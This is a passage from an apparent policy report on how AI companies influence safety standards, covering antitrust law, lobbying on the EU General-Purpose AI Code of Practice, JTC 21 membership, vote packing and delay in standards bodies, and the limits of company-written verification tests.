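The antitrust risk depends on what SAFA does. A shared form for reporting incidents is unlikely to hurt a competitor, but refusing to certify an auditor could drive it out of the market. An agreement among the labs' business partners not to deal with developers that SAFA had rejected could do the same to those developers. The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963). The exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone links to two Texas securities firms,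 without telling the firms why or giving them a chance to respond. The court held that this violated antitrust law, mainly because the procedure was unfair. SAFA could lower its risk by giving reasons for its decisions and letting those affected contest them.

An agreement to slow down would be much riskier. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on shared limits and not exceed them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, according to 24.kg's *OpenAI призывает принять единый стандарт безопасности в сфере ИИ*. One measure he suggests is perplexity, which shows how well a language model predicts text. A safety researcher would consider such a limit a sensible precaution, but it might look to an antitrust lawyer like competitors agreeing not to improve their products.

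Good intentions would not necessarily protect the labs from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. The labs could argue that their case is different because a limit on untested models is not an agreement about prices. But if they defended the limit by citing the dangers of racing one another, their argument would resemble the engineers'.

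The founders could reduce the risk by describing their plans to the Justice Department and asking whether it would be likely to sue, though its answer would not stop a private company from suing. A 2004 law could also help, because it limits the damages some standards organisations have to pay, provided they notify the government. To qualify, an organisation must have open procedures, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. A body run by three labs for their own benefit would be unlikely to meet those conditions, and even if it did, the law would not cover the companies that take part in the body.

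FINRA has better protection from antitrust law because the SEC supervises it. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed an exchange to fix its members' commission rates, which antitrust law would normally prohibit, because the SEC had the power to review the rates and actively used it. Congress could offer SAFA a similar exemption in return for federal approval of its rules. Without an exemption, SAFA's lawyers will have good reason to steer it away from a joint limit on development, even if its scientists think one is necessary.

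## Does company participation change what a standard says?

A company can take part in writing a standard without changing it, because its engineers might lose every argument. Drafters might also give a company what it wants even if it attends no meetings, because they expect it to object otherwise. Finding out whether companies changed a standard requires comparing what they asked for with what happened to the text.

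### What would count as evidence

The case that a company influenced a standard is strong when the text changed, the company had asked for that change beforehand, nobody with different interests had asked for the same thing, and no other explanation fits better. Suppose a draft gives developers two days to report an accident, a lab asks for ten, and the next draft allows ten. The lab may well have caused the change, but if hospitals had also asked for ten days, or another law already set a ten-day limit, the drafters might have made it anyway.

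Membership lists and meeting records show only that a company had the opportunity to influence a standard's text, not that it did. Measuring influence also requires counting failed requests, because a company that asked for fifty changes and got five has less influence than a list of the five would suggest.

The test can't detect influence already in the first draft. It also doesn't show whether a change was bad. Wei and colleagues define influence as capture only if the result also goes against the public interest.

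JTC 21's working documents are confidential, so outsiders can't apply the test to most of its work. They can apply it to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, because the drafters published three drafts before the final text and explained many of the changes they made in the second one.

### Who drafted the Code, and who could talk to them

Thirteen experts wrote the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in December 2024, says the Commission's AI Office chose them partly for their independence, including a lack of financial interests. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Because the labs did not control the drafting, the Code shows how much companies can change a standard by asking.

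The drafters received 427 written submissions in an initial consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). But companies that provide general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the drafters. *Coded for Privileged Access* (April 2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic among those invited. Fifteen of the invited companies, nearly half, were American.

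Other participants couldn't attend these workshops and, according to the investigation's sources, never received the promised minutes. In the larger meetings, they couldn't unmute themselves and had to submit questions in advance through an app, then vote for the ones they wanted answered. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant said they heard then that only minor changes were still possible.

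The Commission did not reply to the investigators before they published. After publication, its spokesperson told Euronews that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had used the same channels, as Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. This claim is hard to reconcile with the separate workshops for providers, which the drafts mention. Google had complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. That was true, but the developers had closer access to the people writing the text.

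The investigators also questioned the independence of three organisations that supported the AI Office: the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera, and the think tank CEPS. Sources said these contractors reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. All three had ties to large model providers. Wavestone, for example, had a contract with Microsoft to promote its AI assistant to French companies. Wavestone would not say what it did for the AI Office, and the other two did not respond. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudswoman in June 2025. These ties could have created a conflict of interest, but nobody has shown that a summary left out or distorted a comment.

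The last few months of drafting are the hardest to follow. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a policy brief that compares the four versions, reports that working-group experts noticed a drop in transparency around the third draft. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) alleges that leading US companies had private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz was a senior Commission official until 2025, but the article is an opinion piece and cites no documents for this claim.

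### Discrimination as a systemic risk

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the Code spells out which risks these are. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024), in *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed six:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over a model;
- the use of models to automate AI research;
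- large-scale persuasion and manipulation;
- large-scale discrimination.

The second draft kept large-scale, illegal discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess. It also added a list of other risks, such as privacy infringements, that signatories only had to consider. Torchio and Goodger write that this draft made assessing discrimination optional, but its text shows that the change came later.

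Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask for discrimination to move to the weaker list, in confidential papers for EU member states that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained. Discrimination moved to that list in the third draft, in March 2025. A provider then had to assess discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning the abilities that set the most advanced models apart.

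Civil society groups wanted the opposite. The *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) warned that providers could avoid sharing information about optional risks by not selecting those risks. The digital-rights group CDT argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that advanced models would amplify existing risks to fundamental rights because so many applications would be built on them.

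This change meets the first two parts of the test, and the main public objections came from the other side. The best alternative explanation is that the drafters could have moved discrimination for legal reasons alone. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to high-impact capabilities, and a fairly simple model can discriminate too. CDT disputes this reading of the Act, which acknowledges international work that treats harmful bias and discrimination as risks. The definition also hadn't changed since December, so something else must have led the drafters to apply it differently, such as the companies' argument, someone else's or their own second thoughts.

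There is no known public archive of the 336 responses to the second draft, so it is impossible to check whether governments or smaller companies made the same request. The identical wording suggests that Google and Microsoft coordinated or copied from a common source, such as a trade association, but it doesn't show that the drafters acted on their request. The new text matched the request so closely that the companies probably had some effect.

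They won only in part. The final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of the kinds listed above, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not on the list, but signatories must also look systematically for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Torchio and Goodger welcome this requirement, though they want a future version to add discrimination explicitly.

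### Outside testing

The first draft asked signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before they deployed a model. The second draft did not require an outside assessment of a particular risk if the signatory could show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the market and if it also had the expertise to assess the risk itself. A signatory that tried in good faith but couldn't find a qualified assessor could also rely on its own tests.

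In this case, the drafters explained their reasons for the change. Providers had told them that there were still few qualified assessors, that the assessments could be onerous and unnecessary, and that the requirement might become a system of approval before release. Other participants had asked for stricter, mandatory testing. In response, the drafters specified when outside assessment was necessary and made clear that a company could disagree with the assessor's recommendations.

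The drafters themselves connect the new text to the providers' objections, which is better evidence of influence than a leaked lobby paper. It is still unclear how much the objections mattered. The drafters had already asked readers of the first draft when outside testing would be unnecessary or counterproductive, so they may have been planning to narrow the requirement anyway.

Some respondents unsuccessfully asked for outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, also objected to mandatory third-party risk assessments in the code's second draft. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the third draft made it harder for providers to exempt themselves, though the institute thought the draft as a whole had become weaker. The final version kept the requirement. Torchio and Goodger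 note that evaluators must get free access to the most capable versions of a model, although a provider can avoid outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies.

The labs therefore seem to have softened the requirement early on, but could not remove it. The exemption could still matter a lot, depending on how strictly the AI Office interprets "similarly safe".

### Incident reports

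The first draft required signatories to report serious incidents and near misses (cases in which a serious incident almost happened). The second draft only encouraged them to report near misses. The change looks like a concession to the labs, but there is no public evidence that they asked for it.

The drafters instead attributed the change to an inconsistency in the first draft. The main commitment covered only serious incidents, but the more detailed text beneath it added near misses. The AI Act itself requires reports only of serious incidents. The drafters could have fixed the inconsistency by requiring near-miss reports in both places, which a safety researcher would probably have preferred. But without a known company request, the change fails the test.

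The second draft also told signatories to concentrate on incidents that are easier to identify, such as deaths and damage to critical infrastructure. It left out violations of fundamental rights, which the Act also counts as serious incidents. Again, no company is known to have requested this.

The final text is more demanding in some respects. The second draft had called for reports "without undue delay", but Samwald and colleagues set fixed deadlines for a first report. For example, a provider has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and fifteen days for a violation of fundamental rights. Some companies may prefer a clear deadline to a vague duty to be prompt, but these deadlines hardly count as a victory for the labs.

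### Copyright, indicators and internal records

The copyright rules also changed in a way that closely matches an industry request. The unsigned industry paper recommended that checks on the copyright status of datasets be subject to "reasonable efforts". In the second draft, developers had to carry out copyright due diligence on datasets they obtained from others. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that in the third draft they were asked only to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Writers' organisations had pushed for stricter rules, so their requests can't explain the change.

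"Reasonable efforts" is a stock legal phrase, and the drafters could have chosen it without copying anyone. But they weakened the duty in the direction industry had requested, while several companies were objecting to it. Together with the treatment of discrimination, this is the strongest evidence that companies changed the Code. Torchio and Goodger add that the final copyright measures mostly cover data that companies collect with web crawlers (programs that copy pages automatically), not data they acquire in other ways.

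The industry paper also objected to the second draft's key performance indicators, which were meant to measure whether a company was keeping its commitments. The third draft dropped them, although the law firm Slaughter and May found in *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* that the drafters had moved some of the copyright indicators into the main text. Other indicators had little value. One measured the percentage of commitments for which a company had written down a procedure, with a target of 100%. A company could have met that target with useless procedures, so the drafters had good reason to drop it even without lobbying.

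Another change may have improved the Code. The first draft required a lab's safety report to the AI Office to match the one it used for its own decisions. Some respondents warned that company lawyers might then insist on approving any research into systemic risks before staff could start it. The second draft dropped the requirement and instead called for the reasoning behind a decision to release a model.

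The drafters do not identify these respondents, but the objection sounds like it came from people who know how a lab works. If it came from the labs, they changed the text in their own favour and may also have prevented a problem. Still, the AI Office lost a way to check whether a company was telling it the same thing it told its own executives.

Several other requests failed. The industry paper called the public transparency requirements excessive, but the final Code kept public transparency mechanisms. Meta described the second draft as "regulatory overreach", and some of the requirements it disliked survived. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) complained on the day of publication that the final Code still placed a disproportionate burden on providers. CCIA Europe is a trade association, and lobby groups have an incentive to complain whatever they get, so its complaint is weak evidence by itself.

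For some changes, there is too little information to tell whether company participation made a difference. Torchio and Goodger report that the final text omits the second draft's commitment to protect whistleblowers. The published evidence does not connect the removal to a particular company's request. EU law already protects whistleblowers, and the commitment largely repeated those rules, so the drafters may have considered it redundant. Their reason is difficult to know because they finished the text in private after comments closed at the end of March.

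The first draft may itself reflect the labs' influence. The drafters drew on a workshop with providers and on promises companies had made at the Seoul summit. The draft centred on a "safety and security framework", much like the safety frameworks several labs had already published. Since the drafters started with a format the labs knew, the labs had no need to request it later. Governments had also encouraged this format, so it was not purely the companies' idea.

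### Who sits on JTC 21

There is more evidence about who takes part in JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, than about what they changed. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025, identified 143 people who appeared to be members. The researchers mainly searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, and added others from posts and conference profiles.

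| Group | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together make up 55%, though the study could not establish whom each consultant represented.

The sample is also incomplete. The Commission told the researchers that JTC 21 had more than 200 experts, though it had no official statistics. If there were exactly 200, the share from companies and consultancies could be from 39% to 68%, depending on who the 57 experts missing from the sample were. Consultants may well have advertised their membership online more than civil servants did, because they sell their expertise, though the researchers see no reason to think that some groups were more likely than others to mention it. The study supports the claim that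 business has a large presence on the committee, but it is uncertain whether business has a majority.

The study tells us much less about frontier labs. It found at least one current Google employee and two who had recently left the company. Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* gives Google at least three members, apparently by counting the former employees. The study names nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. It found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, and two from Amazon. Even if Microsoft and Amazon count as frontier labs, the study found only seven current frontier lab employees among the 143 members.

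More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies, including Philips, which makes medical equipment. As at Appia, manufacturers that use the labs' models may want stricter requirements for those models, so the 78 people from companies and consultancies may not all be allies of the labs.

The Commission acknowledged that industry had a majority but called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It also said civil society was much better represented than in standards for other safety laws. According to Kroet, the Commission promised to cite the finished standards only if they properly served the aims of the AI Act.

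An expert who worked on both the European and the international committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that large US technology companies had pushed JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management. A Microsoft employee who had edited that standard was also editing the corresponding European project. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead, so the companies did not get their main request, but the dispute delayed the work by more than a year. Some participants suspected that large companies wanted such delays.

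The committee agreed to go through ISO/IEC 42001 line by line and keep what suited the AI Act, so the companies may still have got some of the text they wanted. Anyone with copies of both standards can now compare them to see how much of the wording survived. The comparison would not show who argued for each clause, but it would be more informative than another count of committee members.

A similar disagreement arose over the meaning of "risk". ISO's definition covers risks to an organisation, whereas the AI Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The same expert said that using ISO's version would have let companies weigh people's rights against their own profits. The Commission agrees that the definition doesn't fit the Act. Having a separate European committee with a legal text to satisfy made it possible to challenge wording that had gone unquestioned at ISO.

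### Comments and final rules in other fields

Researchers have studied this question for longer in US regulation, where agencies usually publish a proposed rule, the comments they receive and a final rule. Jason and Susan Yackee, in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), examined more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. They recorded whether each commenter wanted more or less regulation and checked which way the final rule had moved from the proposed one.

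The study found that rules tended to move in the direction businesses wanted, but found no comparable effect for other commenters. The effect was stronger when businesses submitted a larger share of the comments. Because the study covers failed requests as well as successful ones, it is more convincing than a collection of lobbying victories. But it can't fully separate influence from the quality of the comments. An agency might agree with businesses more often because they send better information about costs or spot more mistakes.

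Marissa Martino Golden's earlier study, *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998), reached a different conclusion. It examined 11 rules from three agencies and found no clear bias in favour of businesses, even though they submitted most of the comments on many of the rules. When commenters disagreed, agencies tended to listen to those who supported the original proposal. Eleven rules is a small sample, but the study shows why a majority of participants shouldn't count as proof of influence.

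*Influence and the Administrative Process* (2015), by Simon Haeder and Susan Yackee, examines a later and less public stage of rulemaking. Before US agencies issue important rules, the White House budget office reviews them, and interest groups can ask to meet with it. Across more than 1,500 rules, lobbying at this stage was associated with changes to the text. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. The last months of work on the Code resembled this stage because most participants could no longer see the text. If the allegation by Nemitz and Oueslati is correct, the private meetings may have affected what the Code says.

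Accounting is a closer comparison in one respect, because a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), writes the US standards. In 1993 it proposed that companies count employee stock options as an expense, which would have reduced their reported profits. Companies protested, and in 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution against the plan. The board then settled for encouraging companies to record the expense and requiring those that didn't to disclose the cost in a footnote. It acknowledged that it did this to end a divisive dispute, not because it thought this was the best solution. This is an unusually clear case of influence, and the companies succeeded largely by going to Congress. The board made the expense mandatory in 2004, after several accounting scandals.

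*Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting* (2013), by Abigail Allen and Karthik Ramanna, compares board members' backgrounds with the standards the board proposed between 1973 and 2006. It uses letters from the largest audit firms to judge what each proposal would do. Members who had worked in financial services were more likely to propose standards that made accounts more relevant to investors but less reliable, partly because they favoured valuing assets at current prices. This suggests that the professional background of the people who write a standard can affect its content even if nobody lobbies them. It doesn't mean that the members were doing favours for former employers, and many investors may have liked the results. The possible effect of drafters' backgrounds matters more for JTC 21, where company employees can edit the text, than for the Code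 of Practice, where the AI Office tried to choose drafters without a financial interest.

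## Does company participation change whether a standard is approved, when, and who adopts it?

After a standard is drafted, a company can still try to influence the vote, delay the committee or ignore the result. AI standards are too new to show much about voting, so the best evidence on approval comes from two older disputes, over electrical tubing and word-processing files.

### Two contested votes

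In 1980 a US manufacturer, Indian Head, began selling plastic conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls and floors. Almost all conduit was then made of steel, which the National Electrical Code allowed. Many state and local governments adopt this code as law with little or no change. Insurers, inspectors and contractors also follow it, so a product the code leaves out is hard to sell even where the code isn't law.

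The National Fire Protection Association, a private organization with more than 31,500 members, publishes the code. One of its expert panels approved Indian Head's proposal to add plastic conduit. The proposal then needed only a simple majority of the members present at the 1980 annual meeting.

In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the US Supreme Court describes how Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied alone recruited 155, including a sales director's wife and employees from divisions that didn't sell electrical products. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on memberships and expenses. At the meeting, group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits where to sit and when to vote. None of the recruits spoke, and the proposal lost by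 394 votes to 390. If all 230 voted against it, the other members favoured it by 390 to 164.

The association's board rejected an appeal because the steel group had not broken the rules, although it had circumvented them. A jury later found that Allied had subverted the process, and it awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which was tripled under antitrust law. The jury also found that Allied had acted partly out of a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. There was some scientific reason to fear that the conduit would give off toxic fumes in a fire.

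The Supreme Court rejected, by seven votes to two, Allied's argument that it had only been trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law permits. The Court held that a private association doesn't become a legislature just because governments adopt its code, and that a company with a financial interest in a standard and a vote on it can be liable for the harm the standard does in the market.

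The association approved plastic conduit for buildings of fewer than three storeys in the 1984 code, and for all buildings in 1987. The packed meeting therefore delayed approval of this competing product by three to six years.

At ISO and IEC, a company has to win over national bodies instead. Microsoft wanted their approval for Office Open XML, the file format of its Office programs. Some governments were starting to prefer open formats, and ISO had already approved a rival one. Ecma International, an industry association, adopted Microsoft's specification and submitted it in December 2006 to the ISO/IEC committee that is now the parent of the AI subcommittee. Ecma used a fast-track procedure that sends a finished text straight to review and ballot.

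The committee had 30 participating members when the fast track began. Six months later it had 41, according to Computerworld's *Critics*, and the newcomers included Malta, Cyprus, Jamaica and Lebanon. Only participating members' votes count towards the two-thirds majority that a draft needs. Updegrove (2007), in *Microsoft Fails to Gain Approval for OOXML*, published the September result, from which one can work out how the two groups voted:

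| Participating members | Yes | No | Abstained | In favour, without abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 earlier members | 8 | 14 | 8 | 36% |
| The 11 newcomers | 9 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| All 41 | 17 | 15 | 9 | 53% |

The draft failed even with the newcomers' help. It also narrowly failed the other test, because 26% of all national votes were negative and the limit was 25%. Microsoft presented the same result as a success in *Strong Global Support for Open XML as It Enters Final Phase* (2007), announcing the support of 74% of qualified votes.

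Updegrove, a lawyer who follows standards, had predicted that the newcomers would vote yes, presumably at Microsoft's urging. He acknowledged inferring their motive from the results. The evidence from Sweden is more direct. A Microsoft employee there offered two partner companies "marketing contributions" for joining the national committee and voting yes. Microsoft admitted this but said that the employee had acted outside company policy and that it had withdrawn the offer. The Swedish institute cancelled its vote because one company had voted more than once, not because of the offer.

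National bodies had sent in 3,500 comments on the OOXML format. After removing duplicates, the organisers had just over 1,000 issues for a five-day meeting in Geneva in February 2008. Delegates discussed the priorities and voted on the rest without discussion. Countries then had 30 days to change their votes. This time 75% of participating members' votes were in favour and 14% of all votes were against, according to ISO (2008), and OOXML became an international standard. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, but ISO and IEC rejected the appeals that August. Mackie (2008), in *OOXML Reaffirmed, ISO/IEC Reject Appeals*, reports doubts about whether members had seen the final revisions before they voted.

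The draft passed because earlier opponents changed their minds or withdrew their objections. The newcomers alone can't explain the approval, because most of them had already voted yes in the ballot that Microsoft lost. ISO attributes the opponents' shift to the revisions. Lobbying may also have contributed, though it came from both sides, with IBM, Sun and Google opposing the format. In Norway, the national committee grew from six or seven members to 30 during the dispute. Most members wanted to keep the country's no vote, but the national body's managers changed it to yes.

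A frontier lab could try to pack a vote in the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, but it would have to persuade many countries. Recruiting small countries would achieve little in CEN, which weights votes by population. A national mirror committee would be easier to pack, because a few dozen people or fewer may decide a country's vote. No frontier lab is publicly known to have packed a vote on an AI standard.

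### How consensus allows delay

A company can also benefit when a standard arrives late. Committees have to try to resolve sustained objections, so a participant can delay a standard for months by continuing to object. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, describe this as a war of attrition. If participants can't compensate one another or find a real compromise, the side willing to wait longest wins. Some of this waiting may be useful, because participants with a better proposal may be willing to hold out longer.

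Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, studied delay at the IETF, which writes internet protocols. The details below come from Simcoe's 2010 manuscript of the same study. In his model, each committee member backs a different proposal, and the proposals improve over time. In every round, the member with the best proposal offers the others a concession, such as a technical compromise or a cheap patent licence. Each of the others accepts if

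π(x, 0) + γb ≥ βV

Here π(x, 0) is a member's gain from a standard of quality x based on someone else's proposal. The proposer gives up b in making the concession, but the member who receives it gains only γb, where γ lies between 0 and 1. The right-hand side, βV, is what the member expects to gain by waiting for another round. The committee can adopt a standard only if everyone accepts it.

If concessions keep their full value (γ = 1), or if winning brings no private advantage, the committee stops at the best time for its members as a group, which may still mean waiting for the technology to improve. But if winning brings a private advantage and concessions lose part of their value, the members bargain for too long. Each expects to gain from another round, in which its own proposal might win, and the proposer can't compensate all of them for giving up that chance.

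Simcoe tested this on 2,601 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003. He measured how commercial each group was with what he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of email domains on the group's mailing list that belonged to .com or .net organisations in the year before a draft arrived. Over the period, companies' share of IETF participants rose from about 50% to more than 80%.

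Commercial groups might be slower because they work on harder problems. To allow for this, Simcoe compared standards with informational and experimental documents. Those documents go through the same publication process, often in the same working group, but the IETF doesn't endorse them, so companies have little reason to fight over them. Standards took 774 days on average, and the other documents took 595.

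Each additional percentage point of company participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the comparison documents, so an increase of 30 points would add about eight months. When Simcoe compared only documents from the same working group, the estimate fell to 5.4 days per point, or a little over five months for a 30-point increase. The effect was largest for protocols close to the applications people use, where companies had more proprietary technology to protect. Standards with academic or non-profit authors were also slower, by three to six months in most of his estimates. He suggests these authors had less to offer companies in return for the companies' agreement.

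This is good evidence that commercial conflict slows standards, but it doesn't show that anyone stalled on purpose, because two companies can deadlock when each sincerely prefers its own design. Safety standards may also differ from protocols, which most internet companies eventually need. A lab that expects a safety standard only to cost it money might prefer never to have one. It would have less reason to delay if its customers or the law rewarded compliance.

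### Why the European AI standards are late

In May 2023 the Commission asked for the AI Act standards by April 2025. JTC 21, the committee writing them, missed that deadline, and a timetable published by the Council of the EU shows a new request in the second quarter of 2025 with a deadline of August 2026. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start that same month, so standards delivered on the deadline would have left companies no time to apply them. The timetable projected that some standards would arrive even later.

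In autumn 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took several emergency measures. On 30 September they postponed new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). Two weeks later they allowed JTC 21 to publish a draft without a formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive. They also asked it to set up small groups of "already active experts" to finish some drafts. A new calendar then set strict time limits for resolving comments, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025).

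CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that if a draft skips the formal vote, the committee leaves the enquiry comments for the next version, and it calls this measure exceptional and temporary. Skipping the vote gives a company fewer opportunities to stall, but a trade union that spots a serious mistake may also have to wait for the next edition. A group made up of already active experts favours those who had the resources to take part. CMS reports that some drafters expected the faster process to do serious harm.

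EN 18286 went through a formal vote, according to the iTeh Standards catalogue, and is the only one of the main standards known to have been cited in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC also lists planned standards on risk management, trustworthiness, conformity assessment, datasets, bias, cybersecurity, robustness and logging. As of early December 2026, none of these is known to have been published. Once they are, the European Commission will check their substance before citing them, according to its *General FAQ*. EN 18286 was cited about three months after it was published.

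Legislators responded to the delay with Regulation 2026/1744, which postponed the high-risk duties and has applied since 27 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. The start date for uses such as recruitment, education and law enforcement moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI used as a safety component in regulated products, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The postponement benefits companies beyond the extra months, because a system already in service when the duties start has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years.

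Whether companies caused the delay is much less certain. The strongest evidence that they did is the dispute over whether to use ISO/IEC 42001, which reportedly held up the work for more than a year. But the companies that pushed to use it could have believed that reusing a finished standard would be faster.

The Commission's own timing also contributed. Its Joint Research Centre says the Commission made the first request "well in advance" of the AI Act's adoption. The committee could therefore start early, but it had to draft against a law that was still changing. The Act was published only in July 2024, nine months before the first deadline, and the new request came around the time that deadline expired. A company could not have caused any of this from inside a working group, though lobbying over the Act may have prolonged the negotiations.

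The work was also hard because JTC 21 had to turn duties about fundamental rights into requirements an auditor can check, with few earlier standards to copy and hundreds of experts to consult. The Commission's unusual involvement in the working groups, which Hennessy and Mügge describe, may have improved the text, but another powerful participant with firm views can slow agreement. These causes would probably have made the standards late even if no large technology company had taken part, and the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 plausibly delayed them further.

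A more exact answer would require a study like Simcoe's, which was possible because the IETF publishes its drafts and mailing lists. JTC 21 does not publish its own. The openness that the European Ombudsman has asked for might eventually let researchers see who objected, how often and for how long.

A company's incentive to delay a standard also depends on the law. When the high-risk duties had a fixed start in August 2026, late standards would have left companies to comply without the presumption of conformity. In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting the duties only once the standards and other support were ready, or on a final date if they still weren't. Under that rule, a company that slowed the drafting could have postponed its own obligations. The final law returned to fixed dates, so delay no longer directly postpones the duties. However, legislators have already moved the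 dates once, and companies may expect them to do it again.

### Who adopts the result

Winning approval for a standard does not commit a company to using it. Microsoft worked hard to win the ISO ballot on Office Open XML. The approved standard had a strict form and a transitional form, which kept features for older documents. Office 2010 could save Office Open XML files only in the transitional form. Microsoft added the option to save in the strict form in Office 2013, about five years after the ballot.

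The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows a more direct comparison between taking part in writing a standard and signing up to it. When the Commission published its first list of signatories on 1 August 2025, about two dozen companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

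Six of these companies were among those invited to the special workshops for model providers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI then signed in full, and Meta didn't. This fits the claim that companies accept what they helped to shape, but it is weak evidence because the drafters invited so many of the large American developers that hardly any are left to compare them with. The Chinese developers are a poor comparison because they differ in too many other ways, such as how much business they do in Europe.

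Companies also had a legal reason to sign the Code, because the Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than they would have if they complied with the AI Act in their own way. Google signed even though it warned that the Code could slow the development of AI in Europe. It apparently preferred signing to the alternative, so its signature is weak evidence that its earlier comments had made the text acceptable.

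A long list of signatories fits two different accounts of the drafting. In one, engineers pointed out unworkable requirements and the drafters replaced them with better ones, so companies could sign a demanding text. In the other, companies removed whatever would have cost them money and signed what was left. Each may be true of different parts of the Code. For example, the labs failed to remove outside testing, but the drafters dropped large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that labs must always assess.

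The companies' actions after signing would help to show whether the Code required anything new of them. It probably did if a lab began giving outside evaluators free access to its best models for the first time. If a lab only renamed its existing safety framework, signing required very little of it.

Meta's refusal to sign the Code suggests that the Code had some substance. Meta later signed the White House Accord, perhaps because it lets each company decide more for itself, though Meta also had political reasons to sign an agreement with the US president.

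Several large developers have been certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard for AI. Amazon's cloud business announced a certificate in November 2024 for four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use AI models from several companies. Anthropic announced one for its AI management system in January 2025. Google has a certificate for its cloud business, and Microsoft has one for its 365 Copilot assistant. It is less clear what certification OpenAI, Meta and xAI hold.

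A certificate covers only the products and activities it names, so Microsoft's certificate for Copilot doesn't cover every model the company trains. It also certifies the company's processes, not the safety of its models.

Microsoft adopted ISO/IEC 42001, which one of its employees had helped write as an editor. Anthropic isn't known to have had any part in writing the standard, but it had a certificate about a year after publication. Business customers often ask suppliers for such certificates, which is reason enough to get one regardless of who wrote the standard.

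EN 18286, which JTC 21 reportedly wrote against the wishes of large US technology companies, should be a better test once the first high-risk duties apply. If those companies adopt it anyway, the presumption of conformity probably matters more to them than getting the text they wanted.

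## Can verification be trusted when the verified company helped write the test?

A certificate or audit report is reassuring only if an unsafe model would have been unlikely to get one. That depends on who chose the tests as well as who ran them. An invented example can illustrate this with numbers.

### An example with ten tests

Suppose ten tests are relevant to whether a model is safe. A safe model passes all ten, and an unsafe one fails three. Before seeing any results, an outsider thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The standard uses five of the ten tests, and the model passes all five.

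How much this should reassure the outsider depends on q, the chance that an unsafe model would also have passed. Bayes' rule, the usual formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

P(safe, given a pass) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5q) = 1 / (1 + q)

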